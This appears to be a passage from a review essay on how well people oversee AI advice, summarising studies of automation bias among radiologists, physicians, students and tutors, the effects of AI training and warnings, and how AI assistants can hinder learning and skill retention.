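In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger effect of training. They gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one version.

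The ten residents in their first three years recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or a routine follow-up, in 77.3% of cases when the AI's risk estimate was sensible and 45.3% when it was wrong. When the patient had cancer and the AI gave too low a risk, they were right only 48% of the time. The other ten residents were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Wrong estimates hardly affected them. They were right in 90.7% of cases with sensible estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones. After adjusting for the type of case, the odds of following wrong advice were about a tenth as high for advanced residents as for early ones (odds ratio 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to about 0.3).

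The advanced residents distinguished the AI's sensible estimates from its wrong ones, as an overseer needs to, rather than distrusting them all. Asked to rate their confidence in the estimates from 1 to 5, they typically gave the sensible ones 5 and the wrong ones 1. The early residents typically gave the sensible ones 4 and the wrong ones 3.

Residents with four or five years of training nearly always resisted wrong advice, while radiologists with 15 years of experience often followed it. The format may explain much of this difference. The residents read written descriptions of the findings, not images, so someone had already identified the signs for them. If a description lists several classic signs of cancer, anyone who knows those signs can see that a low risk estimate is clearly wrong. A radiologist looking at an image has to decide whether the signs are there at all, and the AI's suggestion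 can influence that decision. The wrong estimates were also far off, by a median of 41 percentage points.

The residents answered anonymously online, so some may have looked things up. Because advanced residents had both more years of training and the breast rotation, the study can't show which protected them. This matters for curriculum planning because a rotation is much easier to move earlier than three years of practice.

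### Tutors who were only more sceptical

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, meaning roughly that it was specific and credited effort rather than talent. GPT-4's verdicts were right 80% of the time. Some screens also showed GPT-4's written reasons, highlights on parts of the praise, or both.

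| What participants saw | Wrong advice followed: tutors | Wrong advice followed: online participants | Right advice rejected: tutors | Right advice rejected: online participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Verdict and reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| Verdict, reasons and highlighting | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

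The tutors followed less of the wrong advice than the online participants did, and the difference was statistically significant except when participants saw the verdict and reasons without highlighting. But the tutors also rejected more of the right advice. The two groups' d′ values, calculated from these rates, are roughly 0.3 to 0.5 and differ by no more than 0.05 in any row. The tutors were therefore more suspicious, like reviewer B in the earlier example, but the two groups were about equally able to tell right advice from wrong. Because the AI was usually right, the tutors were less accurate overall.

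These tutors may not have been experts in any useful sense. They were 22 years old on average, and everyone took the same short lesson on effective praise before starting. Without AI, the tutors judged 69.6% of the examples correctly and the online participants 71.4%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of knowing more, but it shows that people with relevant training can be more sceptical of AI without being better at the task.

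It also shows why comparisons with unaided tutors matter. On the examples that the AI got wrong, tutors were wrong 51.6% of the time without advice and 66% of the time with the AI's verdict. Most of the apparent overreliance in the first column of the table therefore came from the examples being hard.

Experts can also be too sceptical of AI advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis. Those who dismissed the advice were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis.

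Confidence in one's own ability is therefore an unreliable sign of good oversight. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers about their use of generative AI at work. Workers who were more confident in their own ability to do a task reported more critical thinking about it, while those who were more confident in the AI reported less. The survey didn't measure whether the self-confident workers caught more mistakes. Like Chen's tutors, they might have questioned good and bad output alike.

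### Students with classroom knowledge

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 111 medical students 25 exam-style questions about patients and randomly assigned each student to see correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The students had learned medicine mostly from lectures and books. They had finished their foundational courses but hadn't begun their major clinical rotations, according to EndoAI (2026).

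Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, but correct ones didn't significantly raise it. The students who received misleading explanations also tended to be confident whether or not they were right, according to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*. That confidence is a particular problem for oversight, because doubt prompts a junior doctor to call a senior one.

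The result counts against treating foundations as a set of courses to complete, since these students had completed theirs. But the trial included no experienced doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done better. With 37 students in each group, it could also have missed a modest benefit from the correct explanations.

In a larger experiment, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,855 diagnostic decisions from 257 medical students. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The AI was right in 73% of cases, so the net gain was about 3.3 points. If those two effects stayed the same, explanations would raise overall accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 44% of the time. But the students treated the AI with explanations as 15.2 points more accurate than it was, so the explanations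 didn't help them tell its good advice from its bad advice.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) ran separate experiments in which 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with AI help. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, persuasive explanations led the public to trust the AI whether or not it was right, and this effect fades sharply with clinical training, "though not completely". Primary care physicians aren't dermatologists, so a fairly general medical education may offer some protection.

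The people who deferred most to the AI also did worst without it, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Deferring may be sensible for them, because the AI's answer is more likely to be right than their own, but they have little chance of noticing when the AI is wrong.

### Knowing the answer and looking for it

An expert who knows what a tumour looks like can still miss one because she didn't look at that part of the image, and more knowledge wouldn't help her.

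A study used eye-tracking cameras to follow ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service as they read 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of these cases, Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. The typical reader found 71% of those cancers unaided but only 39% with the AI. Readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time when they had the prompts, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

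These readers had the knowledge, because they found many of the same cancers without help. Sánchez notes that the study is small and that the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. Even so, it is a better test than Dratsch's experiment of whether experts fail to use what they know, because it compares the same readers with and without help.

AI support can help radiologists even when it leads them to look at less of the image. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* describes an experiment with mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI support, radiologists looked directly at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and spent longer on the region with the cancer, according to HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography*. Their average score for telling women with cancer from those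 without rose from 0.93 to 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the software directs the expert's attention, it can also do harm when it leaves a cancer unmarked.

In 2010, long before current AI systems, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on automation in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that both experts and novices monitor automated systems too little and follow wrong advice, and that practice alone doesn't solve either problem. They attributed both problems largely to attention. People doing several tasks at once tend to neglect the one that a machine seems to be handling.

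Experts can also reach the right answer and then not act on it. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, Dusunceli Atman's residents sometimes still put the case in the correct BI-RADS category, but in 19.4% of those cases they recommended a next step that fitted the AI's estimate. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that the residents wanted the reassurance of an AI's number when deciding what to do with a patient. The problem may not be specific to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses to a similar extent whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert.

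A hospital therefore needs to find out why its staff miss errors before it pays for more domain education. If radiologists also miss the cancers without the software, they may need more teaching. If they miss them only with the software, the hospital would probably gain more by having them read each scan before they see the prompts. In the dermatology experiments, people tended to defer more to the AI if they saw its explanation before making their own diagnosis.

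### Nobody assigns experience at random

Researchers can randomly assign wrong advice but not 15 years of practice, so the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study may have differed from the beginners in other ways. People who are bad at reading mammograms may move to other work, so those who remain after 15 years could have been unusually good from the start. The experienced radiologists also trained before today's software existed and may trust it less for reasons unrelated to skill. In the dermatology experiments, physicians and the public presumably differed in education, income and how often they had seen a confident colleague be wrong.

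A training programme can give trainees experience, but it can't make them the kind of people who stay in the job. If some of the apparent benefit of experience comes from who stays, adding more practice will help less than comparisons between more and less experienced groups suggest.

A teaching hospital could test part of this without much extra work. It already has to assign some residents to a breast imaging rotation in the autumn and others in the spring. If it assigned them by lottery and tested everyone in the winter on a mix of right and wrong AI outputs, any difference between the two groups beyond chance would come from the rotation. This would separate the effect of the rotation from that of the extra years of training, though it wouldn't show what 15 years of practice does.

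### When the software is better than the expert

Experts may also make decisions worse if they override software that is more accurate than they are. On the 40 test mammograms, a reader who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. At the rates in the table above, the very experienced radiologists would have been right about 71% of the time, and the inexperienced ones about 62%. If the suggestions had been right 90% of the time and the very experienced radiologists had behaved the same way, they would have been right about 79% of the time, well below the software. They would presumably have adjusted to better software, but how much is an open question.

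As software improves, an expert can also make fewer mistakes before her review does more harm than good. Suppose each output is either right or wrong, and rejecting a right one does as much harm as accepting a wrong one. If 30 of 100 outputs are wrong and she catches half of them, her review helps as long as she rejects fewer than 15 of the 70 right ones. If only 10 are wrong and she again catches half, she has to reject fewer than 5 of the 90 right ones.

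In two experiments, people scored lower than the AI. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through six complex written cases. The median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4, now an old model, scored 92% alone. In the tutoring experiment, neither group of people matched the AI's 80% with any version of the screen. Chen and colleagues ask whether such tasks need a human at all, and who would be accountable without one.

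But written cases make the software look better than it would in practice, because somebody has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include. An expert who performs worse than a system on average can still be right to overrule it when she has information it lacks. The student who examined the woman with chest pain may have had such information.

An expert may also be better than the software at certain kinds of cases. In the dermatology experiments, MIT IMES reports, the AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, but people did much better when an image had unrelated features or the symptoms were atypical. An expert who deferred to the AI on the subtle cases and trusted her own judgment on the unusual ones could do better than either alone. She would have to know where the software is weak, which dermatology training alone doesn't teach.

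Pairing experts with software can work well. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial of breast screening with over 100,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method of two readers, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Sánchez suggests that experts benefit more from software that marks a spot on an image than from software that proposes a diagnosis, because they can check the spot by looking, while checking a diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one. That would explain why AI helped the radiologists more than the physicians who worked on written cases, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

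Employers also need evidence that the software is better. Hundreds of American hospitals used a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. The doctors who used it were qualified to recognise sepsis, but they saw one alert at a time and had no way to count the patients it had missed. To find out when its experts should overrule a system, a hospital has to record the experts' conclusions and the system's, and compare both with what the patients turned out to have.

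## Does training about AI help people catch its errors?

A course about AI can help people do better work when the AI is right, because they ask it better questions or take more of its good advice. It can also help them accept fewer of its errors. But a course that makes doctors more willing to follow the software will improve their work on the cases it gets right and worsen it on the rest. The most impressive results for AI training, from physicians in Pakistan and radiology residents in Munich, concern how well people work when the AI is right.

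### Trained doctors in Pakistan, untrained doctors in America

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (*Nature Health*, 2026) reports a randomised trial that 58 licensed physicians in Pakistan completed. All had first taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to recognise its errors, according to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led the trial. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), lists the course topics as using ChatGPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating the output.

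After the course, each physician had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. All of them could consult the usual online resources, and one group could also consult GPT-4o. Graders scored the diagnoses each physician considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% and the other group 42.6%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case.

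That is a large benefit from having GPT-4o, but the trial didn't measure the benefit of the course, because both groups took it. According to the trial's abstract, the result underscores "the critical need for AI education". That might be true if physicians without the course would have gained less from GPT-4o, but the trial didn't test this.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the American trial of GPT-4 with 50 physicians that Sánchez's review describes. Nobody taught the physicians how to use the chatbot. Fourteen had used one once or never, and only eight used one every week. Their scores were 2 points higher with GPT-4, with a confidence interval from a loss of 4 to a gain of 8.

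It is tempting to put the two trials side by side and credit the course with the difference.

| | Pakistan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 58 | 50 |
| AI training | 20 hours | None |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
| Time for up to six cases | 75 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Score without AI | 42.6% | 74% |
| Score with AI | 71.4% | 76% |
| AI alone | 82.9% | 92% |

(The Pakistani figures are averages and the American ones are medians. The 82.9% comes from AcademicJobs' *Cheap AI Chatbots Transform Medical Diagnoses in Low-Resource Areas*.)

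The trained physicians didn't score higher with AI than the untrained ones. The two trials' results differ almost entirely in how the physicians scored without it. The Americans already scored 74%, so they had much less room to improve. The Pakistani physicians may have scored lower because their cases were harder, their graders were stricter, or they were less used to this kind of exercise. The trials also used different models. With so many differences, we can't tell from these two trials how much the 20 hours of training contributed.

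The kind of task may also matter. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, describes another trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Using GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. That gain was larger than in the diagnostic trial, which used the same model.

Goh and colleagues do give a reason to think training could help. When GPT-4 worked alone, it used a prompt that the researchers had refined over several rounds, while the physicians wrote their own. Teaching physicians to write better prompts might close some of the gap, but the trial offers little evidence for this. Physicians who used chatbots more than once a month gained 5 points from GPT-4 and the others lost half a point, but both figures are far too uncertain to support a conclusion.

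Goh and colleagues also suggest building good prompts into the software, which would make training in prompting unnecessary. In *From Tool to Teammate*, for example, clinicians used a custom version of GPT-4 with standing instructions to collaborate on a diagnosis. A hospital that can do the same has less reason to spend training time on prompting.

In the Pakistan trial, the physicians outscored GPT-4o in 31% of cases, although it did better on average. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the trial, told LUMS that these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors the AI seemed to have missed. Human overseers would ideally catch such omissions. Some of the 31% could be luck, though, since scores vary from case to case and a weaker performer will sometimes come out ahead. The physicians may also have learned those warning signs in medical school rather than in the AI course.

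### Ten minutes on how to ask

A much smaller study, *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), does measure what happens after a lesson. Nine radiology residents with less than six months' experience of reading brain scans suggested up to three diagnoses for each of 30 difficult cases. They did ten with an ordinary internet search, ten with a search engine that runs on a language model, and ten with the same search engine after a tutorial of no more than ten minutes. The researchers rotated the sets of scans among the three methods so that differences in difficulty would not favor any of them.

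| | Right diagnosis among the three | High or very high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 32.2% | 18% |
| AI search, before the tutorial | 44.8% | 31% |
| AI search, after the tutorial | 62.5% | 54% |

The tutorial was almost entirely about how to use the tool. It taught the residents to describe the abnormality in detail, especially its location, to include only relevant medical history, and to avoid loaded terms. For example, "juxtacortical" means next to the brain's outer layer, but it is so strongly associated with multiple sclerosis that it can push the model towards that answer. The residents also got a template to fill in and watched two worked examples. The share of their queries that were strings of keywords, like Google searches, fell from about two thirds before the tutorial to less than 5% afterwards.

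Some of the 18-point improvement may have come from practice rather than from the ten-minute tutorial. The residents had to do the session without the tutorial first, so they had already practised on ten cases by the second session. A second group that got the practice but no tutorial would have separated the two effects. The study also had only nine residents, and its statistical tests treated their 262 answers as if each came from a different person.

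The tutorial improved what the residents put into the AI, and so presumably the answers they got, but it didn't cover checking those answers. Kim and colleagues found invented or false statements in 4.6% of the AI's responses before the tutorial and 5.7% after it, so the residents faced about as many as before. They didn't test whether the residents became better at noticing them. The residents became more confident, which was reasonable because they were right more often, but it isn't known whether they were also more confident in their wrong answers. Kim and colleagues want users to be told about the risk of invented facts and to form their own impression before they consult the AI.

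Getting better output still helps overseers, because it leaves them fewer errors to catch. But this only helps people who write the prompts, not, for example, a radiologist whose software marks every head scan automatically.

The study also gives some support to teaching foundations first. Some residents struggled to describe the scans because they didn't know enough neuroanatomy, and residents entered wrong information in 5.8% of the queries, which a prompt template can't correct. The prompting tips may also become outdated sooner than the anatomy, as Hybrid Horizons would predict. They were for GPT-4 Turbo, and telling newer models that they are "a senior neuroradiologist" may be unnecessary.

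### Three planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with a task closer to what overseers do. The trial ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each one.

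Half of the doctors received ChatGPT's six recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of them. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

| | Sound recommendations | Errors in three of six |
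|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Right diagnosis as first choice | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After adjustment, the difference in reasoning scores was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which nobody had tampered with the recommendation. If the second group did as well as the first on those three, its loss on the three tampered cases was roughly twice what the averages show. Its reasoning score and the share of correct first choices on the tampered cases would then both be about 62%.

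So these physicians probably still reached the right diagnosis more than half the time when the recommendation was wrong. Vigilance may not fully explain this, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician, and the rest could not have been misled by it. The planted errors therefore reduced the performance of those who read them by more, on average, than the figures for the whole group suggest.

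Every physician in the trial had taken the training, so the results show that 20 hours of it didn't remove the problem, but not that it had no effect. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30, and the trial would have needed a group of them to find out.

The 14 points may also exaggerate how far the errors misled people. A physician who spots and rejects a wrong recommendation must then solve the case by herself, while her counterpart in the other group starts from a correct answer. She will probably score lower even though she showed no automation bias.

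Missing out on good advice could account for much of the drop. In the *Nature Health* trial, access to GPT-4o raised scores by 27.5 points among physicians from the same country with the same amount of training. The drop on the tampered cases was about 23 points, by the rough calculation above. So physicians given wrong recommendations may have done no worse than they would have with none. This is only a rough check, because the two trials may have used different cases, and one offered a chatbot while the other offered prepared recommendations. But a comparison with sound advice can't establish the abstract's claim that the errors lowered scores "by inducing automation bias". A third group without AI could have separated the effect of following bad advice from the effect of missing good advice.

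The physicians don't seem to have been too suspicious of the AI. When its recommendations were sound, their first choice was right 90.5% of the time, so they can't have rejected much of the good advice they read. Nobody measured whether the training made them more or less willing to accept good advice. The training left room for improvement, since the AI-trained physicians in the later trial by Qazi and colleagues did better with a display that flagged doubtful answers.

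### A warning on the screen

Twenty hours of training is a lot to ask of a hospital. The simplest alternative is a line under the chat window warning that the AI can make mistakes. Kıyak and colleagues tested ChatGPT's standard warning in a randomised trial with medical students, and it did not significantly change the students' diagnostic decisions, according to *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* (Almeshari, Asiri and colleagues, 2026).

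The students may have ignored the warning. They may also have relied on ChatGPT too little for the trial to show a benefit from reducing that reliance. There was no sign that the warning made them reject more good advice, which is another effect a warning could have.

Such warnings probably help little. Almeshari and colleagues surveyed 435 healthcare students in Saudi Arabia, and 75% acknowledged that language models may give inaccurate information, though only 18% had attended any formal training on these models. The survey recruited volunteers through email and social media, so the percentages are rough, but most of these students evidently knew already that chatbots make mistakes. A student needs to know which answers are wrong, and a warning that appears under every answer doesn't help her identify them. If she takes the warning seriously, she may check each answer more carefully, which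 would help, or she may just become more suspicious of all of them, like reviewer B.

People might need stronger warnings about language models than about older software because the models write so fluently. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### A lecture, then a case

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, tried training that was more than a warning but less than a 20-hour course. They gave second-year medical students an introductory lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then worked through a case in a web application, where they ranked the possible diagnoses by themselves, consulted an AI chatbot, ranked the diagnoses again, and rated how much the AI had influenced them.

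The 185 students used the AI shortly after a lecture on its limitations. After consulting it, 65 gave a more accurate ranking, 26 gave a less accurate one, and the other 94 did no better or worse.

Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the AI's influence on them higher than students who didn't change did. They could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was for the better, which an overseer has to be able to tell.

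Hayden and colleagues describe the exercise as a pilot and report no group that skipped the lecture, so the count of 26 students might have been higher or lower without it. The students with the weakest first rankings gained the most. That makes sense if the AI was more accurate than they were, but people who start with an unusually low score also tend to do better on a second attempt by chance. The figures don't show how often students rejected good advice. Some of the 94 who showed no change had presumably ranked the diagnoses well already, while others may have read a correct suggestion and ignored it.

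The exercise may be more useful for teaching than for measurement, because it records each student's opinion before and after reading the AI's answer. A teacher can show a student that he ranked the right diagnosis first, then moved it down and rated the AI as very helpful. Hayden and colleagues recommend that faculty lead a discussion afterwards. Without it, a student whose diagnosis got worse could leave thinking the AI had helped him.

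### Letting the automation fail during training

A lecture tells people that a system fails. Engineering psychologists have also tried letting people experience it. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people operate a simulated process control system, which is the modern equivalent of Bainbridge's control rooms. An automated aid diagnosed faults in the system and recommended what to do about them. The experiment went roughly like this:

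1. The participants learned to run the system and practised with the aid.
2. For some of them, the aid occasionally failed during this practice. The others didn't have this experience.
3. Everyone then managed faults with the aid's help. The researchers recorded how much information each person looked up to verify a recommendation before acting on it.
4. At some point the aid gave a false diagnosis, and the researchers noted who followed it.

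People who had seen the aid fail in training checked its recommendations more thoroughly than those who hadn't, but they still didn't check everything they needed to. Those who followed the false diagnosis tended to have checked little. Checking too little didn't always lead to an error, because the aid was usually right.

Unlike the two trials with trained physicians, this experiment varied the training itself, so it gives better evidence on whether training works. Checking clearly improved, but with 24 people and so few false recommendations, the experiment was too small to establish that the training also made people follow fewer of them.

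One advantage of the measure is that people can check more without rejecting more. An operator who looks up the readings and finds that they fit the aid's diagnosis has good reason to accept it. But checking takes time, which may limit how much people check in a control room or an emergency department.

A hospital also differs greatly from a process control simulation. The operators could verify each diagnosis by looking up a known set of readings, but a radiologist often has no such set. She can look at the scan again, but if she missed the bleed the first time, she may miss it again. Experiencing failures should therefore help most where people already know how to check but have stopped doing so. That describes the breast-screening readers who found cancers unaided but overlooked them with AI prompts better than it describes inexperienced residents who couldn't have found them anyway.

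The errors used in training also need to somewhat resemble real ones. If trainers plant crude errors, people may learn to look for crude errors. If they plant too many, people may learn to distrust the system and reject its good advice once back at work. Raka and colleagues try to avoid both problems with exercises on AI-written notes that mix subtle errors with sound drafts. A radiology department could build a similar exercise from its own records, using scans that the software misread last year and a larger number that it read correctly. This would take one of the two free afternoons and would teach people about the software they actually use.

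### A little knowledge

Short courses could also do harm if they give people just enough knowledge to feel safe. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) report an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI or a human. The researchers looked at how participants' use of the advice varied with their background in AI.

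People with the least experience with AI were slightly more likely to avoid its advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge and levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about something overestimate how much they know.

These results raise the worry that an afternoon course might move people from the first group into the second. They would underrely less and overrely more, without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. The study didn't test this, though, because the researchers randomly assigned the advice but not people's knowledge of AI. People who know a little about AI may have learned it because they already liked the technology, and a course that teaches how systems fail isn't the same as reading about AI in the news. The participants were also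 members of the public identifying aircraft, so it isn't clear how the pattern would look among radiologists.

Fernandes and colleagues found a related problem in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026). They had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test, then asked how many they had got right. The participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population that had worked without AI, but they overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those with higher AI literacy tended to be more confident but judged their own performance less accurately.

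This study suggests that people who know a lot about AI may not notice when they have done badly with it. If a hospital asks its staff after a course whether they feel able to supervise the software, they could say yes even if they can't. The study can't show that AI literacy makes oversight worse, because it didn't measure how often people accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones.

Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, measured both kinds of error. Fifty undergraduates who knew some Python first rated their own programming knowledge and AI literacy, which included understanding AI's risks and knowing how to prompt it. They then worked through 14 programming problems, each with a suggestion from an AI assistant. Eight suggestions were correct and six contained planted mistakes, such as a missing bracket or a loop with the wrong condition.

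AI literacy had no significant correlation with following the bad suggestions or with rejecting the good ones. Students who rated their programming knowledge higher made more correct decisions overall (r = 0.37, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), mainly because they rejected good suggestions less often (r = −0.44). Programming knowledge had no significant correlation with following the bad suggestions.

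This complicates the foundations-first view a little, because knowledge of the field seems mostly to have helped students recognise correct output. That still made them better at telling correct output from incorrect, but it isn't the protection against errors that Quinn and Kapur have in mind.

With only 50 students, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so Pitts and colleagues could easily have missed a modest benefit of AI literacy. The students also rated their own AI literacy, and Fernandes's results are a reason to be cautious about such ratings. A test of their knowledge of AI might have produced a different result.

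The students had some awareness of their own behaviour, however. Those who said afterwards that they had relied on the AI too much tended to have followed more of its bad suggestions (r = 0.36). Pitts and colleagues think teachers could build on this by asking students to predict how they will use the AI's suggestions and to reflect on what they did. A course for radiologists could do the same with the department's own misread scans. Each radiologist would guess how many of the software's errors she had accepted and how many of its correct readings she had rejected, and then see the actual numbers.

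## Does using AI stop people from gaining or keeping judgement?

Radiologists can learn from their department's misread scans only if they can read scans without AI. A trainee who has always had AI may never have learned how, and a specialist may be out of practice. Researchers have to test people without AI to detect either problem, because the AI may have done most of the work that people produce with it.

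### An hour with an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI hinders professionals in learning something new. Their 52 participants were developers who wrote Python at least once a week, and more than half had programmed for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once.

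The developers had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks with Trio. All had instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the whole solution if they asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio, without AI.

Developers who had the AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). Shen and Tamkin report the gap as 17%, or 4.15 points out of 27, although that is closer to 15%. Either way, the gap is fairly large (0.74 standard deviations) and would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.01). The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time, though four of the 26 developers without it failed to finish the second task.

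Of the three skills the quiz covered, the gap was largest for debugging (finding and diagnosing errors), smaller for understanding concepts, and smallest for reading code. This is a concern for oversight because people who check AI-written code need debugging most. Shen and Tamkin plausibly attribute the large debugging gap to practice. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical developer with AI ran into one. But they didn't plan the comparison between skills in advance, so it is less secure than the overall result.

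The developers without AI also scored higher on average at every level of programming experience. The assistant evidently interfered with learning a new library even for experienced programmers, although some of these groups were very small (only four people had programmed for three years or less). This matters for the foundations-first view because professionals keep learning after they qualify. A doctor who passed every exam without AI at 25 may have to learn to read a new kind of scan at 45, when AI is already in use.

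### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the developers' screens and sorted 24 of the developers who had the assistant into six groups by how they used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
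| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 69%, much the same as the developers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Those who let the AI do their checking scored worst and took longest. Typing out the AI's code by hand made no notable difference compared with pasting it.

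*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the results don't show that trainees can use AI safely as long as they ask for explanations. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious, or may have understood more to begin with. We don't know whether the four who handed over everything would have scored 65% if someone had told them to ask questions instead.

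The experiment's conditions probably encouraged people to hand the work to the AI. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as possible, and nobody needed Trio for their job. Some participants who had AI wrote afterwards that they had felt lazy or wished they had read the explanations more carefully. But the assistant only answered questions in a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from tools that carry out whole programming tasks, because using those takes less thought.

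In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did. Mısır had the same problem with his students, but these participants were paid adults in an experiment. Shen and Tamkin solved it by switching recruitment platforms and recording participants' screens. Few universities could record students' screens during homework.

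### Nearly a thousand maths pupils

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, changed the tool instead of letting people choose how to use it. Their experiment involved about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

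One group of pupils practised maths problems with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. A second group used a tutoring version that gave hints but not the answer, and a third practised without AI. All the pupils then took a test without AI. The figures below compare the first two groups with the third.

| | Practice problems | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutoring version | 127% better | About the same |

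According to the abstract, the tutor's safeguards largely prevented the harm. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* adds that pupils with the tutor did no better on the test than pupils who had practised alone.

A teacher who saw only the practice sessions would have wrongly thought the tutoring version was a great success. Pupils who used AI, including high achievers, were also too optimistic about how well they were learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

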